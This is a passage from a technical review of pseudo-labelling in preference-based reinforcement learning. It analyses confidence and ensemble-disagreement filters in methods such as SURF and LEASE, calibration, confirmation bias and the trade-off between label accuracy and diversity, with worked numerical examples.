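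Their full results are more mixed than this suggests. They tested eight kinds of error at four rates, for 32 comparisons per task. PEBBLE had the higher average in 60 of the 64 comparisons on Walker and Cheetah, but in only 17 of 32 on Quadruped. On the three arm tasks, SURF had the higher average in 62 of 96. Each average comes from five runs that vary widely, so the individual comparisons mean little, but the contrast between tasks is hard to attribute to chance. It may be because the arm tasks came with at least 20,000 answers, compared with 1,000 for Walker and Cheetah. With that many answers, the reward model may average out the mistakes before it labels anything itself. However, Cheng and colleagues found that SURF did worse than PEBBLE on the same three arm tasks with similar budgets, and succeeded less than half as often on Hammer.

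People can make errors in 30% or 40% of comparisons. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated robot attempting backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert's hand-written reward. Some of these disagreements could be differences in taste rather than mistakes, but they would still harm a reward model trained to match the expert.

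Information from outside the reward model can still improve SURF when the budget is large. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned reward to a rough hand-written one, such as one based on how close an object is to its target. This improved SURF on Button Press with 2,000 answers and on Sweep Into with 5,000.

### How mistakes reinforce themselves

The main danger of a confidence filter is that it can keep pairs that the reward model has labeled confidently but wrongly. Suppose that in the first 100 comparisons, the robot that leaned further forward was always the faster one. The reward model may learn to reward leaning. Given a new pair in which one robot leans until it falls and the other walks slowly upright, it may score the falling robot higher by a margin of 5. The pair then passes the threshold with the wrong label, and training on it widens the margin.

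This widening is slow. In a simplified case where one pair is trained on its own and each step moves its margin by exactly the strength of the pull, self-training needs about 900 steps to raise the confidence from 0.99 to 0.999. A correct human label on the same pair would bring the margin from 6.9 back to zero in about eight steps. So the bigger problem is probably that the pair never gets a human label, while the error spreads to similar pairs.

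SURF makes this more likely because it shows the teacher pairs on which the three reward models disagree. If all three make the same confident mistake about a pair, their predictions hardly differ, and the teacher is unlikely to see that pair. Online training offers some protection. The agent learns to do whatever the reward model overrates, so clips of leaning and falling robots become more common in the buffer, and the teacher may see some of them by chance. If training used only recorded data and the teacher got no further questions, nothing would correct the mistake.

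Systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones because they don't cancel out. Lee, Lim and colleagues, who apply pseudo-labels to single responses from language models, note that nearly random labels pull in opposite directions and partly cancel out. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the error of a preference predictor trained on pseudo-labels. One term in the bound measures how far the pseudo-labels differ from the true preferences, and it need not shrink as the number of pairs grows. A confidence filter mostly removes pairs with predicted preferences near 0.5, where mistakes are closest to random, but it can't remove systematic mistakes that the reward model makes confidently.

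*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) measured how thoroughly a speech recognition model can absorb wrong pseudo-labels. Before training, a wrong word from a pseudo-label appeared in 10% to 30% of the model's sampled transcripts. After supervised training on the pseudo-labels, it appeared in more than 95%. Reinforcement learning afterwards undid little of this, because the samples had become too similar to distinguish the good ones. The supervised training gave full weight to every word of every pseudo-label, so the effect in SURF should be weaker, but it works in the same direction.

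Label accuracy also doesn't fully predict how much wrong labels harm training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main reason training collapses when language models label their own answers to problems with checkable solutions. Correcting a random selection of the wrong labels did not prevent the collapse. Correcting the ones whose effect on training differed most from that of the true label produced the largest gain.

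### Calibration with few labels

A confidence filter works as intended only if the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If the model is calibrated, about one in a hundred pseudo-labels with a confidence of 0.99 will be wrong.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* applies to reward models for language. It groups predictions by their probability, takes the difference between the average prediction and the actual share of correct ones in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. This can hide the errors that matter for filtering. If a tenth of all pairs have an average confidence of 0.995 but 5% of their pseudo-labels are wrong, they contain ten times as many mistakes as the confidence implies, yet add only 0.0045 to the calibration error. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts predictions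 that are confident but false. In its comparison of methods, the size of the model and how it was initialised had the most effect on the results, and starting from a model already tuned to score responses would have helped much of the earlier work. The small networks in SURF start from random weights, so they lack this advantage.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) studied calibration in control tasks when a reward model learns from a small number of well-chosen comparisons. The method tracks a distribution of plausible reward models, but varies the network's weights along only a few directions to keep the computation manageable. It was at least as well calibrated as four common alternatives, including ensembles and dropout (switching off random parts of a network to get varied predictions). Averaging over several plausible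 models tends to lower confidence where they disagree, so a filter based on the average admits fewer of one model's mistakes. Zhou and Biyik used their estimates to choose questions for the teacher, and whether better calibration would improve pseudo-labels in control remains to be tested.

It made a large difference in one study of language-model responses. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models for individual users and labels single responses as good or bad, so it has to compare scores across prompts. Ordinary pairwise training doesn't make those scores comparable. For example, the two responses to one prompt might score 101 and 100, and the two responses to another might score 1 and 0. Both comparisons may be correct, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. *PerSPL* adds a penalty that keeps the average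 score of each labelled pair near zero. It then uses each user's labelled pairs to convert scores into probabilities, and keeps pseudo-labels above a threshold of 0.6 to 0.9.

Without the penalty, training on pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points for users whose comparisons were part of the main training. With it, pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. When Xu and colleagues left out the pseudo-labels, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. So a fault in the scores that hardly affected training on ordinary comparisons was enough to make pseudo-labels reduce accuracy. SURF avoids this fault because it only compares two segments at a time, but it does not check its probabilities against human answers.

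*PerSPL* also coped with wrong human labels better than SURF did. With 20% of the labels reversed, pseudo-labels still added 3.2 points when the unlabelled responses came from the same language models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they came from different ones. It may help that Xu and colleagues train only a small layer on top of a fixed language model, which makes wrong labels harder to memorise, and restart it from random weights before each new round of pseudo-labels.

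The clearest evidence that models trained on few labels are overconfident comes from image recognition. In *CoVar*, Liu, He and Liu (2026) used a quarter of the usual labels to train a model to identify objects in photographs. The model's confidence was often close to the maximum but only weakly related to whether it was right, and pseudo-labels with confidence above a threshold of 0.95 were correct less than 95% of the time. Raising the threshold made the pseudo-labels more accurate but left far fewer of them.

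Their remedy is to look at the probabilities of the classes the model did not choose. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the label is more trustworthy when the remaining 0.1 is spread over many classes than when it all goes to "dog". This can't work for preference pairs, which have only one other outcome. A single reward model's prediction contains nothing beyond its confidence, so any further check needs another source, such as a second reward model.

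## Filtering by the disagreement of an ensemble

A second reward model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In LEASE, Liu and colleagues generate new pairs by running a policy inside a learned dynamics model, and they use an ensemble of three reward models trained on the same 100 labelled pairs. All three learn to rank the labelled pairs in much the same way. On pairs unlike the labelled ones, their predictions tend to differ more because the random starting weights have more influence. Wide disagreement is therefore a sign that the predictions are unreliable.

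The program measures disagreement on a new pair as the standard deviation of the three predicted probabilities that A is better, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Nabail and colleagues use the same kind of spread for the opposite purpose. They add it to the mean probability and pick the pairs with the highest totals for labelling, so greater disagreement makes a pair more likely to be chosen.

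### Two thresholds

LEASE keeps a pseudo-labelled pair only if

c > τ and s < κ,

where c is the ensemble's mean confidence in the pseudo-label and s is the standard deviation. A common setting for its locomotion tasks is τ = 0.85 and κ = 0.05. The table applies these thresholds to three invented pairs, for which the pseudo-label is always "A is better".

| Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Confidence filter | Disagreement filter |
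|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.008 | passes | passes |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.184 | passes | fails |
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.008 | fails | passes |

The clear case and the near tie have the same standard deviation, so LEASE also needs the confidence threshold. Singhal and colleagues switch off their entropy filter, which rejects near ties, during the first eight iterations. This is probably because barely trained networks predict close to 0.5 for every pair, so the filter would reject almost every pair.

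In the pair with predictions of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, all three networks prefer A, and only the strength of the preference differs. If the program kept this pair and trained every network on the shared pseudo-label, the first two would hardly change, since the slope of their loss is only 0.01. The third network's slope would be 0.40, which would move its prediction towards the others. A disagreement filter therefore removes the pairs that would let one network learn the most from the other two. This is a sensible precaution if those two are overconfident, but it discards useful training data if they are right.

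### The rule's origin in image classification

Liu and colleagues took the double rule from work on images. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) argued that confidence filters do poorly because neural networks are often confidently wrong. Rizve and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy much better among predictions with low uncertainty. To estimate uncertainty, they had a single network classify each image ten times, with a random 30% of its units switched off each time, and took the standard deviation of the ten probabilities. They accepted a pseudo-label only if its confidence was at least 0.7 and its standard deviation was at most 0.05.

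The clearest results come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 labelled images. In the first round, 72.0% of all pseudo-labels were correct. The confidence filter raised this to 77.4%, and both filters together raised it to 94.9%. Only 20,217 of about 49,000 images passed both. After ten rounds, 93% of the images passed, and 90.3% of their labels were correct. After each round, the program relabelled every image and trained a new network from scratch to keep early mistakes from building up.

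The final classifier misclassified 16.5% of test images with the confidence filter alone and 8.1% with both filters. Part of that improvement came from averaging the ten predictions, which lowered the error to 13.7% even without the disagreement filter.

A later test of the uncertainty filter was less favourable. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) added it to FixMatch, an image-classification method that already had a confidence filter. With only 40 labels, the added filter improved accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In the other cases, it improved calibration but lowered accuracy. If the same holds for preferences, a disagreement filter should be most useful when human labels are very scarce.

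### How much the two filters overlap

High confidence and low disagreement are not independent, because three probabilities with a mean close to 1 cannot be far apart. Let d be the gap between the mean confidence and 1, with d no larger than one third. The predictions are most spread out when two networks give a probability of 1 and the third accounts for the whole gap with 1 − 3d. Their distances from the mean are then d, d and 2d, so

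largest standard deviation = √((d² + d² + 4d²) / 3) = √2 × d ≈ 1.41d.

A disagreement threshold can therefore reject a pair only if 1.41d is at least as large as the threshold. The table shows where this is possible for the two values that Liu and colleagues use.

| Confidence threshold | Largest standard deviation above it | Confidence range where κ = 0.05 can reject pairs | Confidence range where κ = 0.08 can reject pairs |
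|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.212 | 0.85 to 0.965 | 0.85 to 0.943 |
| 0.90 | 0.141 | 0.90 to 0.965 | 0.90 to 0.943 |
| 0.95 | 0.071 | 0.95 to 0.965 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | none | none |

For some tasks with a simulated robot hand, Liu and colleagues set the confidence threshold to 0.95 and the disagreement threshold to 0.08. The disagreement filter can't reject any pairs at these settings, so LEASE reduces to a confidence filter on the ensemble's mean. Some software divides by two instead of three when it computes the standard deviation of three numbers. That raises the limit to 1.73d, but the filter could still reject only pairs with a mean confidence between 0.95 and about 0.954.

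The paper calls s a variance in the text but a standard deviation in the formula. If s were the variance, thresholds of 0.85 and 0.05 would also make the disagreement filter useless, because the variance cannot exceed 2d², which is 0.045 at a confidence of 0.85.

The sigmoid function increases the overlap further. Suppose three networks predict margins of −1, 0 and 1 for one pair, and 4, 5 and 6 for another. The margins are equally far apart, but the standard deviation of the probabilities is 0.19 for the first pair and 0.007 for the second. So s partly measures confidence, and it can be small even when the networks disagree considerably about how much better A is.

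Rizve and colleagues' thresholds overlapped much less. Ten predictions with a mean of 0.7 can have a standard deviation as high as 0.46, so their limit of 0.05 could still remove many predictions that met the confidence threshold.

### The full method

LEASE trains its policy entirely from recorded behaviour, as follows.

1. The program trains seven dynamics models on the recorded data and keeps the best five.
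2. It trains the three reward models on the 100 labelled pairs.
3. It starts training the policy with the predicted rewards. At regular intervals, it runs the current policy inside the dynamics models, usually for 10 steps at a time, and stores the simulated runs.
4. When the store is full, the reward models label pairs of simulated runs, and the program applies the double rule.
5. It trains the reward models on the labelled pairs and the admitted pairs, then continues training the policy with the new rewards.

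Unlike in SURF, the reward models go through this update only once. This leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes to compound, but pairs that fail the filter are not reconsidered after the reward models improve.

LEASE also uses a different loss, which adds the average loss on the labelled pairs to the average loss on the admitted pairs. The second average excludes rejected pairs, so a strict filter doesn't reduce the total weight of the pseudo-labels the way it does in SURF. If only 10 pairs pass, each counts ten times as much as one of the 100 human-labelled pairs.

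Neither threshold checks whether the simulated behaviour is physically possible. Three reward models can all score an impossible jump above an ordinary step. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of less accurate dynamics models by varying the number of training steps. On a task in which the hand reorients a pen, more than doubling the prediction error lowered the policy's score by about a third, though scores varied greatly between runs. On a hopping task, more than tripling the error lowered the score by only 3.6 points.

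*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes Sim-OPRL, a method that also runs policies in a learned model of the environment but collects preference feedback on the simulated runs. The labels do not depend on the reward model's existing predictions, but someone has to provide them.

### Effects on labels

Liu and colleagues compared four filtering rules on recorded expert behaviour from three hand tasks: reorienting a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail. A scripted teacher provided the labels for these tasks. The table gives the average label accuracy.

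| Rule | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence and disagreement | 87.4% |
| Confidence only | 86.0% |
| Disagreement only | 85.1% |
| No filter | 85.4% |

These percentages cover the whole preference dataset, including pairs that a filter would reject. They measure how well the reward model predicts preferences, not how many of the admitted labels are correct. Rizve and colleagues reported accuracy for only the selected labels, so their increase from 77% to 95% is not comparable with the 1.4 points here.

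The disagreement filter alone did slightly worse than no filter, which fits the problem with near ties. The gain from adding it to the confidence filter is harder to explain. An earlier version of the paper lists thresholds of 0.99 and 0.05 for the hammer task, and at those values the disagreement filter can't reject anything further. But accuracy on that task was 85.5% with both filters and 84.4% with the confidence filter only. Perhaps the confidence-only runs used a different threshold, or the difference is chance variation between runs. In either case, the disagreement filter can't have caused the difference, and the evidence that it improves label accuracy is weaker than it appears from the table.

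### Effects on policies

The main experiments measure the final policy's performance on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Liu and colleagues trained policies with two standard algorithms for recorded data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions absent from the data, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating values for such actions. The table shows average scores on six locomotion datasets from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Crowdworkers, not a scripted teacher, supplied the preference labels for these datasets.

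| Algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels plus filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |

With CQL, the added pairs appear to replace 1,900 human labels, but with IQL they recover less than a tenth of the gap. Most of the remaining gap comes from two datasets that mix expert behaviour with a weaker policy's. On the hopper version, for example, the score was 94.3 with 2,000 labels and 55.9 with LEASE.

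The CQL result is also less impressive than it looks, because the 2,000-label scores come from an earlier benchmark with different networks and settings. When Liu and colleagues ran the benchmark's own code with CQL and the same 100 labels, it scored 62.8. So 3.4 of the 5.1 points between 59.4 and 64.5 seem to come from differences in the code, not from the number of labels.

One dataset, walker2d-medium-expert, accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 59.4 to 64.4. LEASE raised its score from 77.7 to 98.6, but with a standard deviation of 18 over three runs. On the other five datasets, LEASE averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.0 of the benchmark code with 100 labels. Although the policy improved most on walker2d-medium-expert, the reward model's accuracy on 200 held-out comparisons for that dataset was 85% both before and after adding the pairs.

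Several of these tasks are insensitive to the reward model. With the benchmark code, increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,000 changed the score on halfcheetah-medium by at most 0.1 and lowered the score on hopper-medium by a point. LEASE scored 63.6 with CQL and only 20 labels. We can't learn much about the value of extra pairs from a task on which 1,000 labels are no better than 100, though LEASE's score could be a sign of great efficiency.

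The results without a filter show more clearly that selection matters. Averaged over the same six datasets, adding every generated pair scored about 59.4 with CQL, no better than adding none, and 63.7 with IQL, below the 65.2 from the labels alone. The damage to the reward model was more obvious on two locomotion datasets, where its predicted rewards for individual steps fell into a very narrow range and followed the true reward much less closely than before.

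Such damage may not show up in label accuracy, which depends only on the segments' totals. Suppose the true rewards in segment A are 1, 0 and 1, and the model predicts 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The total is still 2, so the segment's comparisons with other segments don't change, but the policy gets almost as much reward for the bad step as for the good ones.

Stricter filtering did not consistently help either. When Liu and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, the score rose from 127.0 to 130.6 on pen-expert but fell from 78.4 to 70.6 on walker2d-medium, well below the 77.4 reached with the 100 labels alone. They note that stricter filters narrow the data. LEASE's loss may make the problem worse, since the few pairs that pass get the full weight of the pseudo-labelled term. A stricter filter may work on the pen task because its rewards take only a few distinct values, so many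 useful comparisons have a large margin.

### What the generalisation bound leaves out

Liu and colleagues support the filter with a theorem about the reward model's expected loss, which is its average loss on new pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + 4ℛ + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2(Nₗ + Nᵤ))).

Nₗ is the number of human-labelled pairs and Nᵤ the number of generated pairs. The table explains the terms and how a stricter filter affects them.

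| Term | Meaning | Effect of a stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Average loss on the labelled pairs plus average loss on the added pairs, measured against their pseudo-labels | Falls, because confident pairs have a low loss |
| ηΩ | Largest share of wrong pseudo-labels, multiplied by the largest possible loss on one pair | Falls if the admitted pairs have more accurate labels |
| 4ℛ | Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the available reward functions could fit random labels on these pairs | Can fall, because random labels are harder to fit on similar pairs |
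| Square root | Allowance for having a limited number of pairs | No change, because Nᵤ counts pairs before filtering |

No term in the bound penalises a narrower range of pairs. Taken literally, the bound favours a filter that admits only the most obvious comparisons, such as a walking robot against a fallen one. The pseudo-labels would then be almost perfect and the training loss close to zero, even though the reward model might be unable to rank two walking robots correctly.

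Liu and colleagues leave the filter out of their proof because, they say, it does not affect the result. But the theorem they build on assumes that the training pairs are independent draws from the same distribution as the new pairs. Filtering breaks this assumption because it selects pairs using the reward model's predictions. The simulated runs may already break it, since they come from a changing policy and an imperfect dynamics model.

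Counting only the admitted pairs would be more consistent. The square-root term would then grow as the filter became stricter, but only because there were fewer pairs. It would not account for how similar they were, so a thousand copies of one easy comparison would still count as a thousand pairs. To cover filtering properly, the bound would need another term for the difference between the admitted pairs and those the policy depends on.

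The second term also makes the bound too loose to guarantee much in practice. Suppose each predicted reward lies between −1 and 1 and each segment has 10 steps. The margin can then be as large as 20, and the loss on one wrong pair can be almost exactly the same size. If a tenth of the pseudo-labels are wrong, ηΩ is about 2, while a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of only 0.69. The last term does shrink as expected. For δ = 0.05, it is 0.41 with 100 pairs and 0.04 after the program adds 10,000 more.

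A second theorem, about the policy, does include a coverage factor, which measures how much larger the reward errors can be in situations the new policy reaches than in the recorded data. However, the proof applies to a reward model trained only on labelled pairs from that data. Liu and colleagues argue that accurate generated pairs would tighten the result, but they do not prove this for pairs that pass their filter.

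### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement can reveal a mistake only if at least one network does not share it. In the earlier example, a reward model learned from its first 100 comparisons to reward leaning forward. Three networks trained on those comparisons could all learn this and prefer a robot that leans until it falls, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The wrong label would then easily pass both filters.

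How well the filter works depends heavily on whether the networks make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three networks picks the wrong segment in 10% of pairs, and the filter keeps a pair only if all three pick the same segment. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 1,000 pairs, all three are wrong on average in 1 and right in 729, so about 0.14% of the admitted labels are wrong. Now suppose that all three are wrong together in 8% of pairs, and that their remaining mistakes are independent. The filter still removes most of the independent mistakes, but about 8.5% of the admitted labels are wrong, hardly better than the 10% without a filter.

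Adding more networks would not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two sources of error when a language model takes the most common of several sampled answers as correct. A small sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, and more samples reduce this error. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples only make the model more likely to choose it. In a reward-model ensemble, the variation comes from training rather than sampling, but the same reasoning should apply. A thousand networks would give a precise estimate of what this kind of network tends to learn from these 100 labels, which may be to reward leaning.

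Giving each network a different resample of the labels, as in the 2017 experiments, should make the networks' mistakes less alike. But drawing 100 times with replacement from 100 labels gives only about 63 different ones on average, so each network learns from less information. Resampling also can't help if every labelled pair contains the same coincidence. Networks with different designs or inputs might vary more. For example, a network that receives only the robot's height and speed could not learn to reward leaning directly, though it might miss other things that people care about.

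A more direct check is to ask a person about some of the pairs that pass both filters. If the program picks 100 of them at random and the person disagrees with eight pseudo-labels, the error rate is probably between 4% and 15%, however closely the networks agree. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per answer for short robot clips, so at that rate the check would take less than ten minutes. But it would double the number of human labels in an experiment that started with 100.

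## The trade-off between label accuracy and diversity

Spot-checking the pairs that pass a confidence filter shows how many of their labels are wrong, but not which comparisons the filter removed. In the LEASE experiments, a stricter confidence threshold helped on one task and hurt on another, and Liu and colleagues note that stricter filters make the data less diverse. How much this matters depends on which kinds of variety are lost.

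### Situations, behaviours and gaps

One kind of diversity is the range of situations that the pairs cover. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used recorded data to train policies that move a small simulated mass to one of four goals. With 2,000 comparisons for each goal, their method scored 927 out of 1,000 at the top-left goal and 6 at the bottom-right. They attribute the low score to recorded data that rarely covers some regions and to short segments that carry little information. Better labels would probably not have fixed it, because in another of their comparisons, five methods that received 10,000 true rewards instead of preferences scored between 0 and 236 at the same goal.

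Pairs can also cover many or few kinds of behaviour. For example, a robot may be able to cross the same ground by walking or by hopping. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that preference-based methods often settle too early on policies that satisfy only a narrow subset of human preferences. If the robot discovers hopping first, its replay buffer fills with hops, and nearly every new pair compares one hop with another. Thousands of such pairs can be added without showing whether people prefer walking.

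The third kind of diversity is the range of quality gaps, from near ties to pairs in which one robot walks and the other has fallen. A confidence filter narrows this range directly because its threshold sets a minimum predicted gap. It can also reduce the other kinds of diversity. Two good walks rarely differ enough to pass the filter, so a situation that occurs only during good walking will appear mostly in pairs where the other robot is doing badly.

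### Ten segments

Suppose ten segments have true returns (total rewards) of 0 through 9. Of the 45 possible pairs, a filter that keeps only those whose returns differ by at least 5 leaves 15, and each compares one of the best five segments with one of the worst five. The filter removes all ten comparisons among the best five, whose returns differ by at most 4. These comparisons matter most once the policy is good, because its behaviour will then resemble the best five segments.

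Keeping pairs with smaller gaps means accepting more wrong labels. Suppose the reward model's estimate of each return is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. It then misorders 36% of pairs with a gap of 1, 14% of pairs with a gap of 3 and 4% of pairs with a gap of 5. The table shows the effect of raising the filter's minimum gap.

| Smallest gap kept | Pairs kept | Wrong labels | Pairs among the best five | Wrong labels among those |
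|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15% | 10 | 25% |
| 2 | 36 | 10% | 6 | 18% |
| 3 | 28 | 6% | 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 21 | 4% | 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 15 | 2% | 0 | none left |

Raising the minimum gap from 1 to 3 cuts the label error rate by more than half, but it also removes seven of the ten comparisons among the best five segments. At a minimum gap of 5, the labels are almost perfect, but any reward function that puts the best five segments above the worst five fits the correct labels, even one that ranks the best five in reverse order. A policy trained on that reversed function would get its highest reward for imitating the segment with a return of 5.

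A small complication is that the choice of pairs itself gives information about the segments' order. The segment with a return of 9 wins five of the 15 comparisons, and the one with a return of 5 wins only one. If each segment had its own score and training started with all scores equal, the first step on correct labels would raise the best segment's score five times as much as that of the segment with a return of 5, and would put all ten segments in the right order. But this information is available only because the filter in this example uses the true gaps in return. A confidence filter uses the gaps that the reward model predicts, so the order recovered from its pairs is the one the model already had.

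### Generalising from large gaps to small ones

A defender of strict filters can reply that a reward model computes scores from states and actions rather than storing one for each segment, so a rule it learns from pairs with large gaps in return also applies to pairs with small gaps. If the return in the example is the distance walked, and the model learns from obvious pairs that speed is good, it will rank the segment with a return of 9 above the one with a return of 8 without having been trained on that pair.

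This works if the features that separate bad behaviour from good also separate good from excellent, and if the model has learned those features. Suppose instead that the worst five robots have fallen over and the best five walk at different speeds. Rewarding upright posture then fits all 15 labels as well as rewarding speed does, and posture is probably easier to learn.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues give some indirect support to both sides. Their method first learns features of states from recorded behaviour without any labels, then treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. When they cut the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200, average performance on four tasks with a four-legged robot fell by only about 10%, so the method seems to need few comparisons when the features are suitable. But the features learned without labels were not good enough by themselves. Using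 the comparisons to adjust the features as well raised the average score from 533 to 763 on the two-legged Walker and from 663 to 847 on the four-legged robot. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model did worse on running and flipping with the Walker, where its predicted rewards bunched in the middle of the range instead of following the true ones. None of these experiments varied the size of the gaps, so a direct test is still missing.

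Even if generalisation works perfectly, the largest gaps are not the most useful ones to show a person. Take a reward model with one unknown, the weight it should give to speed, and a person whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The information that one answer gives about the weight is proportional to

m² × P × (1 − P),

where m is the true margin and P is the probability that the person picks the better segment. A large difference in speed makes the weight matter more, which is the m² part. But if the person almost always gives the same answer, hearing it once more adds little, which is the P × (1 − P) part. The product is largest at a margin of about 2.4, where the person picks the better segment 92% of the time. At a probability of 0.99 it is about half as large, and at 0.999 about a ninth. A near tie with a margin of 0.5 does little better, at about an eighth.

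So moderate gaps are best in this simple case, and very small or very large gaps waste the person's time. Some methods for language models, such as *ActiveUltraFeedback*, select pairs with large predicted gaps, which could still be sensible if most of the available pairs are close to ties. The formula doesn't apply to pseudo-labels, because they contain no new answer from a person.

### What a wrong label costs

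Random mistakes weaken a set of labels without reversing its overall message, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024), which is about training language models on unreliable preferences, works out the effect of labels that flip independently at a rate e. If the true probability of preferring A is P, a model that fits the flipped labels as well as possible predicts

P + (1 − 2P) × e.

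If each label flips with probability e, the share of labels favouring A moves closer to an even split, and its distance from 50% becomes 1 − 2e times the true distance. For example, if 80% of clean labels favour A and one label in ten flips, 74% of the noisy labels favour A, so the distance shrinks from 30 points to 24.

The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead 0.8 times as large takes 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many labels to detect. Equivalently, a pair with a flip rate of e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean pair.

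*Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018) contains a more general result with the same factor. It concerns the divergence between two probability distributions for a yes-or-no answer, which measures how quickly data can distinguish them. Flipping answers at random at rate e leaves at most (1 − 2e)² of the divergence. Two reward functions that predict different answers for a pair give two such distributions.

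| Flip rate | Value of one pair | Pairs needed to match 100 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 123 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 156 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 278 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 625 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 2,500 |

These values are accurate for near ties but are only upper limits for clear comparisons, which lose more information. Suppose a person without lapses would choose A 99% of the time. A flip rate of 5% then leaves only about 14% of the information about the size of the margin. Without flips, B's 1% share of the answers would show that the margin is large, but random flips raise that share to about 6%.

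Independent flips are at least easy to correct. If the flip rate is known, subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e gives back the true one, which turns the 74% above into 80% again. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its theory and chooses the rate by cross-validation in practice. (DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

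Real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier work on noisy preferences assumed uniform errors unrelated to what the teacher sees. When errors depend on the margin, they fall mostly on close pairs. In the ten-segment example without a filter, 15% of all labels are wrong, but the error rate is 25% for pairs among the best five segments. By the formula, each label on those pairs is worth about a quarter of a clean label. The overall error rate can therefore look acceptable even when labels for the most important comparisons carry little information.

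### Why errors in pseudo-labels are worse

The formula is too optimistic for pseudo-labels because their errors are not independent. Suppose a program adds 1,000 pairs and labels 10% of them wrongly, and 100 of the pairs compare a robot that leans until it falls with one that walks upright. If the errors are independent, about ten of those 100 pairs have the wrong label, and the reward model still learns from the other 90 that leaning is bad. If the errors come from a reward model that scores leaning too highly, all 100 leaning pairs may be wrong and the other 900 right. Label accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second, every leaning pair trains the reward model to prefer leaning. Adding another 10,000 pairs from the same source would add about 1,000 more wrong labels of the same kind.

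Researchers in image classification call this confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) defines it as a network's overfitting to its own wrong pseudo-labels. One remedy it describes is to guarantee a minimum number of human-labelled images in every training batch, so that correct labels continue to counteract the wrong ones. SURF similarly draws human-labelled pairs at every step. This helps only if some of the human labels are relevant to the mistake.

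The bias is worse with fewer human labels, according to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), which tested image classifiers with as few as two labelled images per class. Most of the damage seems to happen early. After the first 25 training iterations, further training corrected the wrong pseudo-labels only slightly, while better pseudo-labels at the start improved the final result. If preference learning behaves the same way, a program should be strictest at the start and let in closer pairs later. A fixed threshold lets in closer pairs only as a side effect of the reward model's margins growing.

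### When candidate pairs are nearly free

If errors were independent, the formula would give a simple way to choose a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate pairs. With no filter, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the set is worth 360 clean pairs. A moderate filter keeps 600 pairs with 10% wrong, which is slightly better, at 384. A strict filter keeps 300 pairs with 2% wrong, which is worth only 276.

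In simulated control, though, there is little reason to stop at 1,000 candidates, because a program can keep drawing pairs until it has enough to train on. The strict filter needs about 3,300 candidates to collect 1,000 pairs, which are equivalent to 922 clean ones. The moderate filter's 1,000 pairs are equivalent to 640 clean ones, and 1,000 unfiltered pairs to 360. By this count, the strictest filter is always best, and its only drawback is that it takes a little more computing.

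A count of clean pairs is a flawed measure because the pairs are not interchangeable. Suppose there are 1,000 segments with returns spread evenly between 0 and 9. They form 499,500 pairs, of which about 99,000 have a gap of at least 5. None of these compares two segments with returns above 4, so segments in the upper half of the range remain unranked against each other. Doubling the number of segments would give about four times as many pairs, but still no comparisons within that upper half.

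For pseudo-labelled pairs, a useful measure of a filter is which kinds of comparison it still lets through. The number of pairs is easy to increase, and label accuracy can be high just because the filter has removed the difficult pairs. For pairs that a person labels, the number still matters, since each answer uses the same amount of a small labelling budget whether or not it repeats an earlier one. Coverage matters for these pairs too, but for a different reason: repeated questions waste part of that budget.

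### Coverage against uncertainty in B-Pref

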